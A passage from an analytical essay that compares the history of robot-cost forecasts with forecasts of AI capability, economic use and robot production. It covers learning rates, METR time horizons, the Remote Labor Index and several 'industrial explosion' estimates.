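The 50 percent learning rate that ARK Invest assumed for industrial robots requires a product of 1. If γ is 1, engineers must be able to improve each part of the robot without affecting any other. Robot arms don't seem to allow this. A stronger wrist motor is usually heavier, so the elbow and shoulder must carry more weight and may need stronger motors too. Rethink Robotics could not change Baxter's springy joints without redesigning the whole robot.

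A robot arm seems more likely to have a product of 3 or more, but nobody appears to have measured it, and prices don't settle the question. The learning rates calculated earlier correspond to a product of about 2 to 4 using ordinary dollar prices, or 1.2 to 1.9 using inflation-adjusted prices. The lower range would make robots surprisingly easy to improve.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. Real engineers use what they know instead of changing parts at random, and they sometimes redesign a product so that its parts affect each other less. The model also relates cost to the number of attempts at improvement, and cumulative production is only a rough substitute for that number. It is also very hard to measure γ separately from design complexity.

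In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested whether technologies improve more slowly when their parts interact more. They found an engineers' map of how parts affect each other for only one technology with a known improvement rate, so they used patents instead. For each of 27 technologies, they searched the 100 most-cited patents and counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words in their patents tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count.

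That is decent support for a crude measure, though it leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Aircraft had the highest word count, and the top five also included milling machines, which, like robots, are powered and must move precisely.

Basnet and Magee also describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that chips are unusual because they handle information at very low power, which lets designers isolate the parts from one another electrically. A machine that handles a lot of power needs closely matched parts to be efficient, and its side effects grow with the power. Limits on weight and space also push designers to use one part for several functions. These constraints all apply to a robot arm, which has to carry its own motors as well as its load.

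### Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts

Cost studies can't test how well forecasters predict what people will do with a technology, but an older set of predictions comes closer to doing so. In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and that about 45 percent did. The futurist Andy Hines later judged the same list himself and found that 49 percent had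 clearly come true and another 25 percent were close, so the overall result doesn't seem to depend much on the judges.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, which included transport, materials, defence, aerospace and health, at most about half were correct. The best-rated forecasts included "Pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation, and another was about excavating with nuclear explosives.

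Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list, which Muehlhauser takes as evidence of great overconfidence. He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, so there is no baseline. Some of the successes may have been easy. The number of computers in the US was already growing by about a quarter each year, so forecasting that businesses would use them widely required no great insight.

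### Skilled forecasters or an easier field?

The same two people wrote all 100 forecasts, so general forecasting ability can't explain why the computing forecasts did so much better, though the two may have known more about computers than about medicine or aircraft. Albright's explanation is that the technologies underlying computing already had long records of falling cost and rising capability in 1967. Cheaper components let more people experiment, and their work helped keep the trend going.

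The blogger Dan Luu provides some evidence of skill in forecasting. He scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found that those who applied one big idea to every subject did badly. Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential progress almost everywhere, got 7 percent right by Luu's count, though Kurzweil's admirers put the figure at 86 percent. Even on computer chips, Kurzweil forecast accelerating progress when engineers widely expected some of the old gains to end. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of computing did much better, but he picked them from memory, so he may have remembered mainly the successful ones.

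Luu praises Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders for their vision of where computing was going. Gates applied the same experience to robots in 2007, and his analogy worked much less well. One person's record can't prove much, but it suggests that part of his success came from the field he was forecasting. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, also casts doubt on expertise. He found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on their way, and that specialists were no more accurate in their own subjects than anyone else.

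Other evidence suggests that robots may not be especially hard to forecast. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than most, as were those about computers. They could not explain why. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the US defence research behind such findings, which grew from 310 forecasts to 1,055, with similar results for computers and robots.

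The likely explanation is that these researchers asked a different question, namely whether a predicted event happened and how close it was to the predicted date. A forecast that a driverless vehicle would finish a desert course can be right even if hardly anyone buys one for years afterwards. Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and a sales forecast is partly a prediction of effects.

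Long-range forecasts have also been accurate outside commercial computing. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had "respectably high" accuracy. So other fields can share some of computing's features, although its combination of them was unusually favourable.

### Six features to look for

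Unit cost is more likely to keep falling predictably when a technology has a standard unit, such as a watt of solar capacity, that stays comparable for decades. It also helps if the design has few interacting parts and if supplying the next customer takes little new engineering.

The product should also make up a large share of the customer's total cost, unless the other costs are falling too. Demand has to be elastic enough to keep output growing, and an imperfect unit should still be useful. The table shows how six technologies compare on these features. Entries marked "(m)" are based on measurements or published estimates, and the rest are judgements.

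| | Standard unit | Few interacting parts | Large share of cost, or other costs fall too | Cheap copying | Tolerance of error | Elastic demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Yes (m) | Yes | Partly (m) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solar modules | Yes (m) | Partly | Yes (m) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Robot arms | Partly | No | No (m) | No | Rarely | Not enough (m) |
| Robot vacuums | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
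| Humanoid robots | Partly | No | Not yet | Not yet | Depends on the job | Unclear |
| AI models | Partly | Unclear | Varies | Yes | Depends on the task | Probably |

Transistors and solar modules have long cost records in a consistent unit. Transistors are rated "partly" for cost share because, in Nordhaus's example, a computer's other parts were getting cheaper more slowly than its processor. They rate well on tolerance of error because makers can discard faulty chips before sale, and a slow processor still gets the right answer.

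The price elasticity of demand needed for steady growth depends on the learning rate. At a 20 percent learning rate, it is about 3, well above the 1.54 that Adachi and colleagues estimate for robots in Japan. At the transistor's learning rate of 45 percent, it would be only about 1.2, which the same customers would have met. Robot makers were held back by the combination of ordinary learning and moderately elastic demand.

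The elasticity entries for transistors and solar modules are judgements, because output grew for several reasons at once. Solar module output grew by about 37 percent a year while the price fell by about 11 percent, but governments subsidised solar for much of that time. Robot vacuums clearly benefited from a low starting price, but recent sales have grown while the average price has risen.

The entries for humanoids are the least certain, because most buyers so far have wanted them for purposes other than labour. A humanoid would score well on total cost if it could work without engineers or attendants. Learned control might also make its skills cheap to copy, as π0.7's ability to fold shirts with unfamiliar robot arms suggests.

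An AI model is very cheap to copy. Suppliers can count the words it processes, but a word from a better model may be worth much more. Running the model accounts for most of the cost of some uses and a small part of the cost of others, such as work that an expert has to check.

These features come from the same cases scored in the table, so their fit with those cases is not an independent test. Forecasts for humanoids and AI models will provide a better test, because most of their target dates have not yet passed.

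A technology that scores poorly can still spread, as Waymo's taxis and Amazon's warehouse vehicles did. In both cases, forecasters would have learned more from safety records or warehouse designs than from extrapolating hardware prices.

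## What the record means for forecasts about AI

Most robot forecasts were wrong about sales or useful work, and many AI forecasts are about neither. A prediction that AI will be able to do a week of programming by itself is about capability. A prediction that software companies will then ship twice as much is about economic use, and a prediction that AI will fill the world with robots is about physical production. The history of robots has very different implications for each kind of prediction.

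### What AI can do

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

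Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given a forecast of about 7 hours by November 2026. That is nearly four times too low, whereas ARK's forecast of robot sales was more than five times too high.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more careful forecast. In January 2026 the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The forecast now looks about right, although METR has since changed its tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

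The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date of any milestone by only about four months. The doubling time matters more. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes just under two years at the current pace, but more than three and a half years if each doubling takes seven months.

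The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Few people would have forecast this sixteenfold rise, though it can't happen again because a share can't exceed 100 percent.

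AI progress is less clear on tasks that software can't grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

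*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the trend is misleading even for technical work. Naam inferred METR-style horizons from benchmark scores and compared them with data on everyday work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the inferred horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap was smaller at lower reliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50 percent horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

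At tenfold growth a year, a ninefold gap equals about a year of progress and a 33-fold gap about a year and a half, if everyday performance improves as fast as benchmark scores. Naam says it improves more slowly, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish this, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But if the gap keeps widening, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to what AI can do in an office, even if the trends continue.

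These are good reasons for caution about capability forecasts, but the robot record is not one of them. Forecasters of cobots and home robots mostly misjudged how many people would buy the machines and what the machines would do for them. Capability forecasts don't cover either question, so factories' reluctance to buy robot arms isn't evidence about time horizons, just as it wasn't evidence about the number of transistors on a chip.

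### What people produce with it

A free robot arm would cut the cost of a typical installation by only about a third, and free computer code may have a similar limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

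| Stage of work | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Thirty percent more finished software is a large gain by most standards, but a forecast of output based on the amount of code would have been far too high.

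Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights chosen for illustration, is

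Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code, H is the human effort available to turn it into a product, and Y is finished output. All three start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.

| Code (A) | Human effort (H) | Finished output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |

Once AI has nearly tripled the amount of code, even unlimited code adds almost nothing, but making human review and release 50 percent more productive still adds a great deal. It is therefore more useful to forecast how soon AI will take over review and release than how cheaply it can write code.

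The bottleneck in software could loosen much faster than its equivalent in robotics. Code review is done on a computer, so a better model can do more of it everywhere at once, while a robot integrator has to visit each factory. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages. Their paper dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

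Releasing more software doesn't guarantee that people will use more of it. The researchers checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The link between robot sales and useful work is similarly weak. However, the app data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

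AI research provides some evidence against a lasting bottleneck. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving. METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's broader estimate is a doubling of the pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more cautious, warning that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. The two views are compatible because a doubling of progress, though a huge effect, is still much smaller than the increase in code.

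Capability can also matter suddenly once it passes a threshold. Suppose a freelance project costs $500 from a person and $20 from an AI agent, and the client has to pay someone to check the agent's work. If the work fails the check, the client hires the person after all. The table gives the average cost per project in this invented example, using the two scores from the Remote Labor Index and a possible future one:

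| Cost of checking | 2.5% success | 41.3% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $558 | $364 | $120 |
| $250 | $758 | $564 | $320 |

The agent goes from wasting money to saving more than a quarter when checking is cheap, but it is still not worth using at 41.3 percent when checking is expensive. Forecasts of economic use should therefore be most reliable for work that is cheap to check and complete in itself, such as a data-processing script with a known correct answer. They deserve more doubt where an expert has to check all the output, or where the output has to wait for a laboratory, a regulator or a customer.

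### Forecasts that AI will multiply robots

Several forecasters expect AI to cause very rapid growth in robot production. They generally suppose that AI can control robots well enough to replace human workers, and then ask how quickly factories could build the robots.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts with about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each. He assumes that cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of production, so ten doublings bring it down to about $10,000. He expects demand to reach a billion robots a year. Carmakers make about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. At 80 kilograms per robot, converting half of that capacity would yield roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. He calculates that reaching that rate without car factories would take 17 years if production doubled every year.

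*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses on robots that build more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that full automation would shorten this to about a year at first, partly because American manufacturers produce output each year worth roughly half as much as their buildings and equipment. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, until the amount of physical labour doubled in days or weeks. Forethought bases this upper limit on living things, since fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days.

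Forethought assumes that the number of robots must double one to five times before growth becomes twice as fast, which corresponds to learning rates between 50 and 13 percent. It admits it has no trustworthy experience curve for robots. The only robot figure in its table is ARK Invest's 50 percent learning rate, which rested on about one doubling of output. The estimates calculated earlier for industrial robots, 16 to 45 percent, fall within Forethought's range, but the 9 percent calculated from Unitree's humanoids alone falls below it. A learning rate lower than ARK's would slow the explosion without ruling it out.

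*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates growth without using a learning rate. It uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if machines replaced every worker and production methods stayed the same. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Starting from today, when few suitable robots exist, total output would take several years to double.

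The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* depicts an even faster build-up. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that Forethought's pace was perhaps two to four times slower than that. In the discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, another reader expected production of a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

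*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) is more conservative because it assumes that ordinary people run the expansion. Denain and Rivière counted parts and factories and looked at how quickly production grew in past emergencies. During the Second World War, for example, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

| Forecaster | Starting point | Learning rate | Doubling time | Outcome |
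|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | 10,000 humanoids a year | 20% | about 3.6 months, or a year without car factories | 1 billion a year in under 5 years, or in 17 |
| Forethought | Robot stock that last doubled in 6 years | 13–50% | about a year, later days or weeks | No date |
| Binder | Today's economy, with 2017 methods | None | about a year for the automated sector | Robot production in the tens of millions within a few years of the arrival of AI that can do human cognitive work |
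| Denain and Rivière | 16,000 humanoids in 2025 | None | 6 months at present | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |

### Todd's forecast at the pace of industrial robots

Todd's learning rate is reasonable. Industrial robots had learning rates of 16 to 27 percent before adjusting for inflation. Over ten doublings of cumulative production, those rates would reduce the price of a $100,000 robot to between $17,500 and $4,300, a range that includes his figure of $10,000. At Unitree's 9 percent, the robot would still cost about $39,000.

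The growth rate matters far more. Annual output would have to double almost 17 times to go from 10,000 robots to a billion. Doing this in five years would require a doubling every 3.6 months, which is as fast as METR's time horizons are growing. Denain and Rivière estimate that production of robot arms doubles every 98 months. Robot installations in factories grew at almost the same rate over the decade to 2025, so the estimate doesn't just reflect a few weak years.

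| Time for output to double | Years to reach 10 million a year | Years to reach 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (Todd, with car factories) | 3 | 5 |
| 1 year (Todd, without them) | 10 | 17 |
| 3 years (average across five kinds of robot) | 30 | 50 |
| 98 months (robot arms) | 81 | 136 |

Starting from the roughly 54,000 humanoids likely to ship in 2026 only reduces the last figure to about 116 years.

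Falling prices wouldn't close this gap at the price elasticity of 1.54 that Adachi and colleagues found for industrial robots in Japan. A fall from $100,000 to about $10,700 would raise sales around 31-fold, to 310,000 a year, but Todd's ten doublings require a thousandfold increase. That would take an elasticity of about 3.1 or robots that do much more useful work.

The 136-year figure therefore shows what would happen if capable AI did not change the demand for robots. It is not a sensible forecast for humanoids, whose shipments are growing much faster than it implies. Todd instead assumes that robots can truly substitute for people, and says demand will be lower if their performance is "janky". If he is right about capability, the slow growth of industrial robots is weak evidence about demand, because a machine that can take over most manual jobs is a different product from an arm that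 needs an engineer for each job.

Production would still face physical limits, and Denain and Rivière are a better guide to them than a calculation based on the weight of cars. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Today's output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand, but think that exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck. Even 15 million a year, though very large by the standards of robotics, is less than a sixtieth of Todd's billion.

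AI that can manage factories and design parts could raise these limits, as Todd and Forethought both expect, but neither the robot record nor wartime production shows by how much. Such a forecast also needs separate evidence that AI will make robots able to do the work and that factories can then build many more of them.

### If AI can do the engineering

Integration was expensive because it needed skilled people at every site, and AI may soon supply much of that skill. Binder argues that hardware was never the main problem. Industrial arms have had more than human strength and precision for over half a century, but someone had to program every movement because the arms could neither see nor think. On this view, engineering was scarce throughout the history of robots, so that history is a poor guide to a world where engineering is cheap.

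The best objection to using the robot record against forecasts of physical automation is that AI could do some of the work of setting up a robot. An AI agent that can do days of software work could write the robot's program, set up its communication with the machines around it, test the layout in simulation and draft the safety documents. Learned control might remove the need for some of that work.

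In the small factory described earlier, the robot arm cost $40,000 and everything else cost $80,000. If half of that $80,000 paid for engineers' time and AI cut that half by 90 percent, the installation would cost $84,000. The payback period would fall from 2.5 years to 1.75, almost as much as if the arm were free. In the version of the example with a slow robot, frequent stoppages and monthly changeovers, however, it would only fall from 10.5 years to 7.4. If AI also solved those three problems, it would fall to 1.75 years. Solving them would therefore be worth more to that factory than cutting the cost of installation.

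Some of the remaining cost is for physical work, since someone has to make the gripper, bolt down the guards and check for obstructions such as a pole. Forethought suggests that AI could first direct human workers, and estimates that better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate is speculative because it assumes that AI can bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best. Using AI to direct workers is quite plausible on a smaller scale. For example, a factory's own technician could install a robot by following an AI system's instructions, instead of waiting for an integrator.

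Robot prices can't show whether this is happening, but other figures could:

| Measure | Recent figure | Sign that AI is cutting the cost of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Total installed cost, as a multiple of the arm's price | About 3 | A clear fall, without dearer arms |
| Engineering hours for a job that is new to the integrator | No published series | A fall of half or more at ordinary sites |
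| US firms with 1 to 4 employees that use robots | 0.8% | Several times as many |
| Robots on production lines that close | Some large manufacturers scrap them | Routine reuse on other jobs |
| Industrial robots installed per year | Just over 600,000 in 2025 | Well above the 806,000 that the IFR expects in 2029, with much of the growth in small factories |

The engineering hours would be the most direct evidence, and integrators could publish them now. Small firms' use of robots would be more convincing, because it would also show that the robots were worth buying, but the government surveys that measure it take years to appear.

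The same figures could count against the objection. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, by November 2029 AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a person more than 13 working years. If integrating a robot arm still costs twice as much as the arm itself by then, a shortage of engineering skill can't have been the main obstacle.
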